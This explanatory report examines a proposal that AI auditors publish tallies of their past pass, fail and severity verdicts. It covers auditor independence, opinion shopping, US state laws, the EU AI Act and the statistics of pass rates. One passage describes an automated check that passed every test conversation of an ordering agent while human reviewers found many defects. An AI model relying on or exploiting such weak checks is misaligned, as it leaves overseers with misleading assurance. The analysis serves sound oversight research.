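# Requiring AI Auditors to Publish the Distribution of Their Past Verdicts

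## What is an AI audit verdict, and what would the rule make public?

An AI auditor is an outside organisation that examines an AI system, or the company that built it, and reports a conclusion, called a verdict. A verdict may be a pass or a fail, an opinion on a graded scale, or a severity rating, such as "high", for a single flaw. Some auditors are commercial firms with a background in cybersecurity or accounting. Others are nonprofits that specialise in one danger, such as AI help with biological weapons, and a few governments run their own testing institutes.

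Under one possible disclosure rule, every auditor would have to publish a tally of its past verdicts: how many clients it passed, how many it failed, and how severely it graded the flaws it found. The purpose would be to show outsiders which auditors are lenient with their clients.

### What auditors do

People in the field use its terms loosely. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US policy group, uses "third-party AI assessment" to cover testing, auditing and verifying. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification, evaluation and audit separately. Verification means confirming one specific claim, such as how much computing power a developer spent on training. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it. An audit is a systematic examination,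 by someone qualified, of a company's activities, records, technology and claims, which gives other people assurance that the claims are accurate or that the company meets a standard.

One kind of audit, a system audit, tests a single product, such as a model that screens job applicants, against set criteria. The verdict applies to the version the auditor saw. Developers change their systems constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

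An audit of a developer's practices examines the company, including who can copy the model, who signs off a release, and whether staff follow the safety policy when a deadline is close. Brundage and colleagues want more of these audits because a model can do harm inside a company that never releases it. When they wrote in January 2026, most outside assessors still looked at models and saw little of the organisations around them. A later example of a company audit is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

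In a red-team exercise, testers act as attackers, trying, for example, to make the system leak private data or explain how to build a weapon. They usually report a list of findings, each with a severity rating, and often give no overall pass or fail. The rule would therefore need two tallies, one for overall verdicts and one for findings.

Some verdicts are hard to classify. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anyone tallying verdicts would have to decide whether to count this one as a pass.

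Two passing verdicts can also mean very different things. Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing the most advanced systems. They propose four levels of assurance, from the lowest, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, to the highest, where the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet achievable.

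### Who pays, and what that does to a verdict

Commercial auditors usually get their fees from the companies they examine, which also negotiate the scope of the work and can hire someone else next time. Brundage and colleagues describe AI assessment as funded by a mix of such payments and philanthropy, and carried out under one-off confidential contracts. Sometimes the evaluator's name is also kept secret.

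The effect on verdicts doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. Suppose an invented firm, Pellworth, audits a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines. In 400 attempts, its testers get the chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose six times. Pellworth rates a flaw "high" if it could cause serious harm in ordinary use and "medium" if it takes unusual effort to trigger. The six questions were oddly phrased, though a worried patient might well type something similar. The client's engineers truthfully point out the odd phrasing and mention a filter due next month. The lead auditor, who knows that the contract comes up for renewal in spring, rates the flaw "medium", and the chatbot passes. Under Pellworth's rules, a single "high" would have made the result a conditional pass.

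Every sentence in her report is true, and another careful auditor might have made the same call. But close calls become a problem if they keep favoring the client. Leniency here means a tendency to give a better verdict than a competent, disinterested auditor would give on the same evidence. It is almost impossible to detect in one report but might show up across a hundred.

A narrow scope can lead to the same result. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for a broader endorsement. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and so has an interest in stricter rules for them, but the point doesn't depend on her authority. CDT cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools and appears to have been too narrow to change employers' practices much.

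The people misled in such cases are relying parties, meaning those who act on a verdict without having paid for it. Brundage and colleagues have users, insurers, investors and policymakers in mind. Relying parties want an accurate verdict, but only the client chooses the auditor, and the client wants a good verdict. Opinion shopping is when a client picks or changes its auditor to get a kinder verdict. It can work even if no client ever leaves, because the auditor only has to think that one might.

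Making an auditor's fee independent of its findings helps only a little. Brundage and colleagues agree that payment should not depend on findings, but add that an auditor may still believe its chances of future work do. They note that in other industries, an auditor commonly counts as too dependent on a client that supplies 10% or 15% of its fees. There are so few frontier AI developers that a firm that specializes in auditing them could struggle to stay under either figure.

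Nonprofits that take no fees face similar pressure because they need access, and a developer that dislikes a report can decline to share its next model. In Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her they have to be careful because "we want them to let us back in".

### The 2026 argument over who evaluates AI companies

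The profession was small at the start of 2026, with a few hundred full-time staff working on safety evaluation of frontier systems, according to Brundage and colleagues. Later that year, AI agents undergoing hacking tests attacked real business and government websites. Lost Coast Outpost reports that the heads of leading AI companies then committed to outside evaluation. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. California passed two laws, one setting standards for verification organisations and one creating a registry of evaluators.

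On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access like that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports a cool reaction. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, expected evaluators working inside a company to befriend the staff and then find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

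Both also distrusted Anthropic's plan to keep the right to make redactions, although Amodei had ruled out removing a finding merely because it was unfavourable. In METR's October assessment, METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were meant to keep confidential information from speeding up its competitors.

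According to Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, some White House officials and AI executives also thought the existing evaluators were too close to the top companies. One of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI was married to a man who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR, which took part in that investigation, replied that he had joined the board after the investigation ended. METR has also said that it takes no money from frontier developers. Defenders of the evaluators said that the research community has always been small and that former lab employees are well suited to the job.

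Bak-Coleman (2026) continued the criticism in November with *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, which traces the funders and former employers of people in the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of twelve evaluation groups. In his follow-up post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, he argues that the employment check in the coalition's own conflict-of-interest standard misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard does not address an evaluator's hope of future access.

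Meanwhile, demand for auditors grew. In late September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Desai objects that the accord doesn't specify who may act as an auditor or what independence requires. In December, the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, found no deadline for the auditors to finish.

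Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But it acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for it.

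Nearly all of this argument concerns the auditor's income, its staff's friends and former employers, and the documents it may see. These are reasons to suspect leniency. The disclosure rule would instead address the verdicts themselves, by requiring auditors to publish the distribution of their past verdicts.

### What an auditor would publish

A verdict distribution is the share of an auditor's verdicts that fell in each category over a stated period. Two years of figures for Pellworth, the invented firm with the medical chatbot, might look like this.

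| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Audits completed** | 50 | 60 |
| Pass | 36 (72%) | 51 (85%) |
| Conditional pass | 10 (20%) | 6 (10%) |
| Fail | 4 (8%) | 3 (5%) |
| **Findings recorded** | 400 | 500 |
| Critical | 8 (2%) | 5 (1%) |
| High | 48 (12%) | 35 (7%) |
| Medium | 164 (41%) | 190 (38%) |
| Low | 180 (45%) | 270 (54%) |

A conditional pass here means that the client passes once it has fixed certain named problems. The table identifies no client and describes no flaw, so it contains very little that a developer could call a trade secret. This is an advantage because so much of the evidence in this field is redacted.

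Two changes look suspicious. The pass rate rose by 13 percentage points in a year, and the share of findings rated critical or high fell from 14% to 8%, even though Pellworth recorded about eight findings per audit in both years. One explanation is grade inflation, a rise in favourable verdicts that better systems don't account for. Pellworth's staff may have drifted into writing "medium" where they used to write "high". Or the clients may have got better at fixing their worst flaws before the auditors arrived.

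### The hypothesis and the main doubt

The case for the rule is that outsiders learn almost nothing from a pass if the auditor fails almost nobody, and they currently have no easy way to identify such auditors. Suppose an insurer is pricing cover for two medical chatbots, one certified by an auditor that passes 99% of its clients and the other by an auditor that passes 70%. If the insurer knew those pass rates, it could charge the first chatbot's developer more or ask for a second opinion.

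The developer bought its certificate to impress people like this insurer, and it has now learned that an easy pass impresses them less than it used to. Some developers will start to look for an auditor whose pass is still credible, and auditors can anticipate this. When Pellworth's lead auditor hesitated between "medium" and "high", her only commercial consideration used to be the spring renewal, which favored "medium". Now she also has a commercial reason to choose "high", because a firm that never gives that verdict will have to publish that fact. If all this works, grading will become more honest even though clients still pay their auditors and no regulator re-examines individual audits.

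The main doubt is that a high pass rate may simply mean good clients. An auditor's case mix, meaning the kinds and difficulty of the systems it assesses, affects its pass rate however strict it is. For example, an auditor that passed 98 of 100 systems must have passed at least 18 unsafe ones if 20 were unsafe, but it may have judged every case correctly if only two were. Its published figures would be identical either way, and it is hard to say how far statistics can separate the two possibilities.

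A high pass rate may also reflect good clients. While audits remain voluntary, the developers who ask for one are probably more careful than those who don't. Brundage and colleagues think that the prospect of outside review may lead companies to invest in safeguards earlier, which would raise pass rates by making systems safer. An insurer that marked down every auditor with a high pass rate would then penalise some careful auditors. Conversely, an auditor that takes on mostly bad systems could fail half its clients and look strict in the table, while still passing many systems that it should have failed.

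## Which AI auditors issue verdicts that can be counted, and what must they disclose today?

As of early December 2026, none of the main laws, bills and standards on AI auditing in the US and EU requires auditors to publish how often they pass or fail their clients. Outsiders could still build a rough tally for the few auditors whose verdicts are public and fall into clear categories. Most AI audits fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

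### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's law on AI hiring tools, Local Law 144, has produced the most closely studied set of AI audits. An employer in the city may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The auditor calculates the share of applicants in each sex and racial group whom the tool selected or scored above the median. A group's impact ratio is its share divided by the share for the most successful group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7.

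Local Law 144 requires the auditor to report statistics but not to reach a verdict. US employment regulators generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discriminatory impact (the four-fifths rule), but the law sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool scores 0.4 can comply by posting the figure, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), tried to collect every such audit that appeared online between July 2023, when the law took effect, and early November 2024. They knew of no public repository, so they spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. They found 44 reports by 11 auditors, containing 116 audits if the results for one tool and one type of job count as one audit.

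An outsider could use the four-fifths rule as a pass mark, but the pass rate would depend heavily on what counts as one result. If each audit counts as one result, 47% would pass, because the other 53% had at least one group with a ratio below 0.8. Most audits give separate sets of results by sex, by race and by the two combined. If each set counts as one result, the pass rate rises to 77%, because only 23% of the sets contained a low ratio. Gerchick and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Wright and colleagues, which found that 96% of 386 individual ratios from 13 audit reports exceeded 0.8. The samples differ, but part of the gap arises because a single low ratio is enough to fail an audit, so audits that report more ratios are more likely to fail.

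These rates are not good evidence of an auditor's strictness, because the ratio describes the tool. An auditor in this system would more likely be lenient earlier, when choosing the data. The law allows auditors to use test data if an employer has too few real applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Another used test data in which the tool selected every group at exactly the same rate, and a tally would count both audits as clean.

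Missing data causes a similar problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the auditor left them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if all these applicants belonged to whichever group was under examination, as many as 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure dropped to 28%.

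Even counting the audits was difficult. Some employers posted audits that appeared to share an underlying analysis, so a careless count would include the same work several times. In 3.4% of the audits, the researchers couldn't identify the auditor. Employers and auditors often posted a new audit at the same web address as the previous year's, which erased the earlier result, and one report disappeared before the team had saved it properly.

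Each auditor also produced few reports. In sixteen months, the consulting firms Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced about 20% of the 44 reports (roughly nine), and BABL AI produced 16% (roughly seven).

### Passes, certificates and severity grades

Some auditors add a verdict that Local Law 144 doesn't require. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that stated whether a tool had "passed" various audit standards, and cite BABL AI's audits of Eightfold's matching model as examples. Those audits lacked demographic data for the vast majority of the applicants the tool had evaluated. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool in any respect.

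Even a strict auditor might have few published failures, or none, because the public sees an audit only if the employer or vendor chooses to keep using the tool and post the result. A vendor with a bad draft report can fix the tool first, and an employer can stop using it. Employers also have wide discretion to decide that their tool falls outside the law.

Another auditor, Warden AI, rated results with traffic-light colours. In one of its audits, based only on test data, every result was green, meaning "clear". Colours are easy to count, but readers also need to know how bad a result must be to turn yellow. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors state a determination and publish the guidelines they used to reach it. Some auditors already state determinations, but they have no agreed guidelines to follow.

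Certificates are easier to classify. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems, including responsibilities, risk assessment and internal review. A certification body examines the organisation and either grants a certificate or doesn't. Its auditors grade any shortfall as a major or minor nonconformity, and the client must correct the major ones before it gets the certificate. A weak applicant therefore usually passes late and rarely fails. Companies advertise their certificates but not their refused or abandoned applications. The proportion of applicants that had major nonconformities at the first visit would be more informative than the pass rate, but only the certification body has that figure.

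This type of certificate also covers the management of AI, not how well any particular model behaves. Desai describes a newer product that adds technical tests. It pairs a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a company's controls, with a certificate for AI agents called AIUC-1, and includes retesting every quarter. Quarterly tests would give an auditor four times as many results to count as annual tests, and might catch some of the grade changes that an annual certificate does not show. Readers would benefit only if someone published each round's results.

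Red-team exercises probably produce the most countable verdicts, because one exercise can yield dozens of graded findings. In conventional security testing, many firms score software flaws from 0 to 10 using a common system called CVSS. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high", and scores of 9.0 or more are "critical". The scale was designed for software flaws, and it fits poorly when the flaw is a chatbot's willingness to give dangerous advice. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), finds little agreement on the key risks of AI systems or how they might arise. Without that agreement, two competent firms could grade the same finding differently, and a firm's share of "high" findings would partly reflect its own definitions. The findings also usually go to the client under a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders can't count them.

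### Reports by frontier evaluators

METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute test the most advanced models. Apollo Research is a private evaluator known for work on deceptive behaviour in AI, and the institute is part of the British government. Their reports mostly describe what a model could do, how the evaluators tested it, and how confident they are. A typical conclusion is a paragraph with several qualifications, which makes it hard to tally, as with METR's verdict on Anthropic's July models.

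*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines what 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and early 2025, disclose. By my count, thirteen came from developers and seven from METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes. The paper scores each report from 0 (absent) to 2 (comprehensive) on nine items. Three are general: the justification for the method, its assumptions and its limitations. The other six cover who the evaluators were, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the process protected its integrity, and whether anyone reviewed the work.

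The average score was 0.86 out of 2. Reports scored highest on their limitations (1.30) and on what they had evaluated (1.25), and lowest on access (0.35) and integrity (0.15). The integrity item covers how the developer selected the evaluator, who paid, and what conflicts of interest existed. Only three of the 20 reports gave any of this information. All three were developers' own publications, two from Google and one from Cohere, and Staufer and colleagues note that even these tended to describe contracts with people who served as human baselines in the tests. All seven reports from outside evaluators scored zero on integrity.

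The scores measure how fully a report describes its own process, so a poor evaluation can still score high. For example, a report that said it had no outside review and justified the omission would get full marks on that item. The sample is also nearly two years old. But the gaps matter to anyone comparing evaluators, since only seven of the 20 reports disclosed what access or resources the evaluators had.

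Staufer and colleagues also interviewed ten people who design, run, write up or study AI evaluations. Several said that people currently judge evaluators informally, by their reputation and impressions of their work. A published record of verdicts would at least give people something more concrete to discuss.

### What US states require

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The requirement covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must already publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires them to hire an independent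 auditor every year to check their compliance with the Act's rules on that framework.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also cover the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer must post a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website within 30 days of receiving the report.

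This should give outsiders a regular verdict that they can sort into categories such as compliance, compliance with deviations, and non-compliance. The verdict would cover whether the developer followed the rules and its own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework might get a clean report more easily. The developer may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. DLA Piper notes that the Act does not explicitly give any state body the right to see the unredacted version.

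From 2029, an Illinois state agency must publish anonymised, aggregated statistics on critical safety incidents every year. The Act does not require the same for audit results, although the agency will receive a redacted copy of every audit report and could easily count the results.

California's governor signed the state's two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a status called independent verification organisation (IVO), for AI auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency has designated as having expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria. The chaptered text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, requires each IVO to send the agency and the legislature an annual report, starting no sooner than a year after its designation. The report must contain:

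- summaries of the IVO's standards and methods
- changes to its governance policies or funding that bear on its independence
- changes to the information in its application.

The list doesn't include audit results, so an IVO could pass every client for a decade and comply with its reporting duty without disclosing that. SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire an IVO, but it gives them a reason to want an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor examined it under a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence, which would make the court a relying party too.

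From January 2029, the companion law, AB 1405, will allow only auditors on the state's public registry to offer or conduct audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with California law. According to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the registry will publish each auditor's name and contact details, its accreditations, the laws under which it conducts audits, a description of its services in up to 500 words, and its standard operating procedure, with trade secrets removed. If the auditor makes claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods, the procedure must explain the basis for them.

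The results go to the client in a report that must also include the evidence behind them, any limits on the audit and, where appropriate, remedies for each deficiency. The auditor must keep this material for at least ten years, so every registered auditor will have the raw data for a verdict distribution. Compiling it would take little work beyond agreeing on the categories. The public may report an auditor's misconduct through the registry. The law provides for the state to retain those complaints and share them with other agencies, but doesn't require it to publish them.

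As introduced in May, S10373 (New York State Senate, 2026) would require large developers to hire a verifier every year to assess whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. The verifier itself would have to publish a summary within 60 days of finishing its report, and the developer would link to it. From 2029, developers could use only state-accredited verifiers.

Verdicts would be easier to tally under the New York bill than in Illinois, because a reader could in principle find all of a verifier's summaries on that verifier's website. Illinois auditors' verdicts will be scattered across their clients' websites, as the Local Law 144 audits were. However, the New York bill would exempt the full reports from public-records requests and let a state office decide what the summaries must contain. If the office didn't require a clear statement on compliance, the summaries might be as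 hard to classify as METR's reports. The verifier would also judge whether the developer's redactions were legitimate.

Virginia has so far only ordered a study. Its General Assembly told a joint commission to evaluate a possible framework for IVOs, including a licensing scheme, and to report by 1 November 2026. The six matters the commission had to consider included the available measures of risk, other states' practices and the cost to the budget, but not the auditors' record of past verdicts. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects Virginia legislators to take up a licensing bill early in 2027 if the study works as intended. The coalition advises lawmakers on such bills and favours them.

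The Illinois Act, SB 813 and the New York bill all forbid fees that depend on the auditor's findings. They also have rules meant to exclude auditors with conflicts of interest.

### Federal proposals, voluntary standards and the EU

DLA Piper describes a bipartisan federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the government would license and oversee the IVOs that large developers hire. The firm's short account doesn't mention a duty to publish outcomes. A licensing authority could presumably require this, but that would depend on its powers and the final text.

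As Desai describes the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, an independent committee of the developer's board would oversee the outside auditor's findings and the company's response. The committee could act on the auditor's verdicts, but it would see only those on its own company and couldn't tell from those whether the auditor is unusually generous.

The AI Evaluator Forum, the coalition that Bak-Coleman criticised, has a voluntary standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for the evaluator's independence, access and openness about its work in an individual assessment. An evaluator could meet those conditions in every assessment without tallying its conclusions across them.

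The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a record of unfavourable verdicts. For certain high-risk systems, a developer needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess such systems. Article 45 requires a notified body to tell that authority which certificates it issues, refuses, restricts, suspends or withdraws. It must also tell other notified bodies when it refuses, suspends or withdraws approval of a company's quality management system. A developer applying for an assessment must declare that it hasn't lodged the same application with another notified body.

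These duties make opinion shopping harder, because a second notified body can learn that the first one refused. They should also let an authority calculate refusal rates, although applicants that withdraw before a decision may not appear in them. The public will get a more favourable picture, because the Act's database of high-risk systems will show any certificate and the notified body that issued it but will not list refusals. Certificates will also cover a limited part of the market, since the Act lets developers do their own assessments for most of the high-risk uses it lists. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further on publication by requiring large online platforms to publish graded audit opinions.

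### What outsiders could compile

A determined researcher could assemble partial tallies from the following material.

| Published material | What a reader could count | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 audits, since 2023 | Ratios below 0.8; passes where the auditor states them | Audits that employers overwrote or never posted |
| ISO 42001 certificates | Certificates by issuer | Refusals and abandoned applications |
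| Frontier evaluators' reports | Conclusions about risk, after a reader has classified them | Unpublished evaluations; often the terms of access |
| Illinois audit reports, from 2028 | One compliance verdict per developer per year | Redacted passages |
| New York summaries, if S10373 passes | Compliance verdicts, where the summary states them | The full reports |
| EU database of high-risk systems, once in operation | Certificates by notified body | Refusals |

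The Local Law 144 audits are the best place to start, because Gerchick and colleagues have published their dataset and code, including the auditor's name for each result where they could identify it. Someone could extend the dataset to later years and compare how often auditors used test data or left applicants out. Those rates might be a better measure of leniency than the impact ratios.

For the most advanced models, the Illinois reports look more promising, but they will accumulate slowly. If the Act covers six developers, the number that signed the White House accord, and three auditors share the work equally, each auditor would issue two verdicts a year. By the end of 2032, after five rounds of audits, each would have issued ten verdicts, and changing one would move its pass rate by ten percentage points.

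## What can a pass rate show about leniency?

An auditor's pass rate depends on how it judges and also on who its clients are. Call a system unsafe if a competent, disinterested auditor would fail it. Let *u* be the share of an auditor's clients with unsafe systems, *a* the share of safe systems that the auditor wrongly fails, and *m* the share of unsafe systems that it wrongly passes. Then:

pass rate = (1 − *u*)(1 − *a*) + *u* × *m*

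The first part is the safe systems that pass, and the second is the unsafe ones that pass. A lenient auditor has a high *m* and usually a low *a*, because it settles doubtful cases in the client's favour.

### One figure and three unknowns

The disclosure rule would make the pass rate public, but *u*, *a* and *m* would stay unknown. Very different auditors can therefore publish the same pass rate, as these four invented auditors do.

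| Auditor | Clients with unsafe systems (*u*) | Safe systems failed (*a*) | Unsafe systems passed (*m*) | Pass rate | Unsafe share of passed systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30% | 10% | 10% | 66% | 4.5% |
| Lenient | 30% | 2% | 60% | 86.6% | 20.8% |
| Strict, with careful clients | 4.25% | 10% | 10% | 86.6% | 0.5% |
| Draws lots | 30% | 34% | 66% | 66% | 30% |

The strict and lenient auditors in the top two rows have equally risky clients. Anyone who knew this could identify the lenient auditor from the pass rates, and a customer relying on its passes would face more than four times the risk of one relying on the strict auditor's. But a strict auditor with careful clients has the same 86.6% pass rate as the lenient one, and only about one in 200 of the systems it passes is unsafe. A low pass rate doesn't prove skill either. The auditor that draws lots gives worthless verdicts,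 yet it passes 66% of its clients, the same as the strict auditor in the top two rows.

Finer grades don't solve this. With three grades instead of two, an auditor publishes two independent figures, but there are eight unknowns: two for the true mix of systems and six for how the auditor grades them.

If outsiders knew any two of *u*, *a* and *m*, the pass rate would give them the third. AI researchers already use this fact when they have one language model grade another's answers. The grader makes mistakes in both directions, so the share of answers it marks correct is a pass rate with the same flaw. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its score is too high when the true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above. They correct the score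 with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the notation used here, it is:

share of safe systems = (pass rate − *m*) / (1 − *a* − *m*)

For the lenient auditor this gives (0.866 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.02 − 0.6), which is 70%, the correct value. Lee and colleagues estimate the two error rates from a sample of answers that people have also graded. A published verdict distribution could not replace that sample.

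The correction doesn't work for an auditor that never fails anyone, because there are no reported failures to scale up. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a case of this in an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. An automated check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, while human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. The check passed them all because its result depended only on crashes and a few fixed rules, not on the grades a model gave the conversations. A later analysis of 220 conversations found that this model had written notes about suspected bugs in 125. An audit firm could likewise record many serious findings and still pass the client, which is a good reason to publish the tallies of findings and overall verdicts side by side.

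Even so, a rough idea of *u* would be enough to catch the worst cases. If 30% of the lenient auditor's clients have unsafe systems, at most 70% deserve to pass. Since the auditor passed 86.6%, it must have passed more than half of the unsafe ones, whatever its value of *a*. This calculation covers only final verdicts, though. An auditor that made half its clients fix serious flaws before passing them would have done a lot of good that its pass rate didn't show.

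### When the lenient auditor looks stricter

Case mix can also make the stricter of two auditors look more lenient. An auditor that is stricter with both systems that are easy to make safe and systems that are hard to make safe can still have the higher pass rate if it audits a larger share of the easy ones.

| | Easy systems failed | Hard systems failed | Overall fail rate | Fail rate at an equal mix |
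|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict auditor | 9 of 90 (10%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 14% | 30% |
| Lenient auditor | 1 of 20 (5%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 25% | 17.5% |

The lenient auditor fails more of its clients overall only because most of them have hard systems. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The last column removes it by standardisation, which means calculating each auditor's failure rate as if both had the same mix of easy and hard systems. With half easy and half hard, the strict auditor's rate is the average of 10% and 50%, and the lenient auditor's is the average of 5% and 30%.

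Any mix would rank these two auditors correctly, because one is stricter on every kind of system. When each auditor is stricter on a different kind, the ranking can depend on the mix. Suppose auditor A fails 10% of easy systems and 30% of hard ones, while auditor B fails 5% and 50%. At an equal mix, B looks stricter, by 27.5% to 20%. If nine systems in ten are easy, A looks stricter, by 12% to 9.5%. Whoever chooses the standard mix then decides which auditor looks stricter, so it would be more useful to publish the rates for easy and hard systems separately.

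Standardisation also makes the scores less precise. The strict auditor has audited only ten hard systems, and they now count for half its score. The 95% margin of error on its 30% is about 16 percentage points either way. Even with 100 audits each and a perfect classification of systems, the gap between 30% and 17.5% could plausibly be due to chance.

The classification won't be perfect. Hospital statisticians have an easier job and still disagree about how to do it. The UK's fertility regulator adjusts clinics' success rates for factors including the patient's age, the cause of infertility and the number of earlier treatments, yet a prominent doctor criticised it for adjusting too little. For AI audits, sensible categories might include the type of product, who can use it, and whether anyone has audited it before, but nobody has shown which of these predict deserved failures. Some differences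 between clients, such as how seriously management takes the audit, may never be recorded.

An auditor shouldn't classify its own cases as easy or hard after reaching its verdicts. If the lenient auditor moved four of its failed hard systems into the easy group, its standardised fail rate would rise from 17.5% to 23.6% without any change in its verdicts.

### How many audits it takes

Suppose an auditor has failed one of its 12 clients. Its fail rate is 8.3%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 38.5%. An auditor that normally fails one client in 500 would have a small chance of recording at least one failure in 12 audits, and an auditor that normally fails more than a third of its clients would have a similar chance of recording at most one.

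Telling a 10% fail rate from a 20% one takes about 200 audits per auditor, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Telling 10% from 15% takes nearly 700. The busiest auditors under New York City's hiring law each produced about nine reports in sixteen months, and at that rate they would need about 30 years to reach 200. An auditor issuing two verdicts a year under the Illinois Act would need 100 years.

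Findings accumulate faster than verdicts. Pellworth, the invented auditor of medical chatbots, recorded 400 findings from 50 audits in its first year. But findings from the same audit tend to be similar, because a careless developer makes many similar mistakes. Eight findings from one client therefore provide less evidence about leniency than eight from different clients.

### What league tables of clinics and employers found

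If governments published auditors' pass rates, newspapers and consultants would probably rank the auditors. Statisticians have studied similar rankings for decades, mostly in health care and education, and are sceptical of them.

Marshall and Spiegelhalter (1998), in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, studied 52 UK clinics that carried out 25,730 treatments in a year. The clinics' adjusted live birth rates ranged from 4.9% to 23.7%, and 18 clinics were significantly above or below the national average. To test how reliable the rankings were, they simulated the table 10,000 times, each time drawing every clinic's true rate from the range its data allowed. They could confidently place only one clinic in the bottom quarter and five in the top quarter.

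The certainty of a clinic's rank depended heavily on how many treatments it had performed. One clinic ranked sixth from the top with a success rate of 21.5%, but with only 82 treatments, it couldn't be placed confidently even in the top half. Large clinics in the middle of the table could be ranked only a little more precisely. Bourne Hall, with 1,315 treatments, ranked 25th from the bottom but could have been anywhere from 15th to 36th. Changes in rank over time were just as unreliable: another clinic fell 22 places in a year when its success rate had not changed significantly. An AI auditor is unlikely to have even 82 comparable verdicts soon.

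Parents who use school league tables also have to predict how a school will perform when their child attends it. *The Limitations of Using School League Tables to Inform School Choice* (2009) found that only a handful of schools could be distinguished from the average, or from each other, on predicted future performance. An insurer has a similar problem when it uses an auditor's 2026 figures to judge a certificate issued in 2028, because half the auditor's staff may have left by then.

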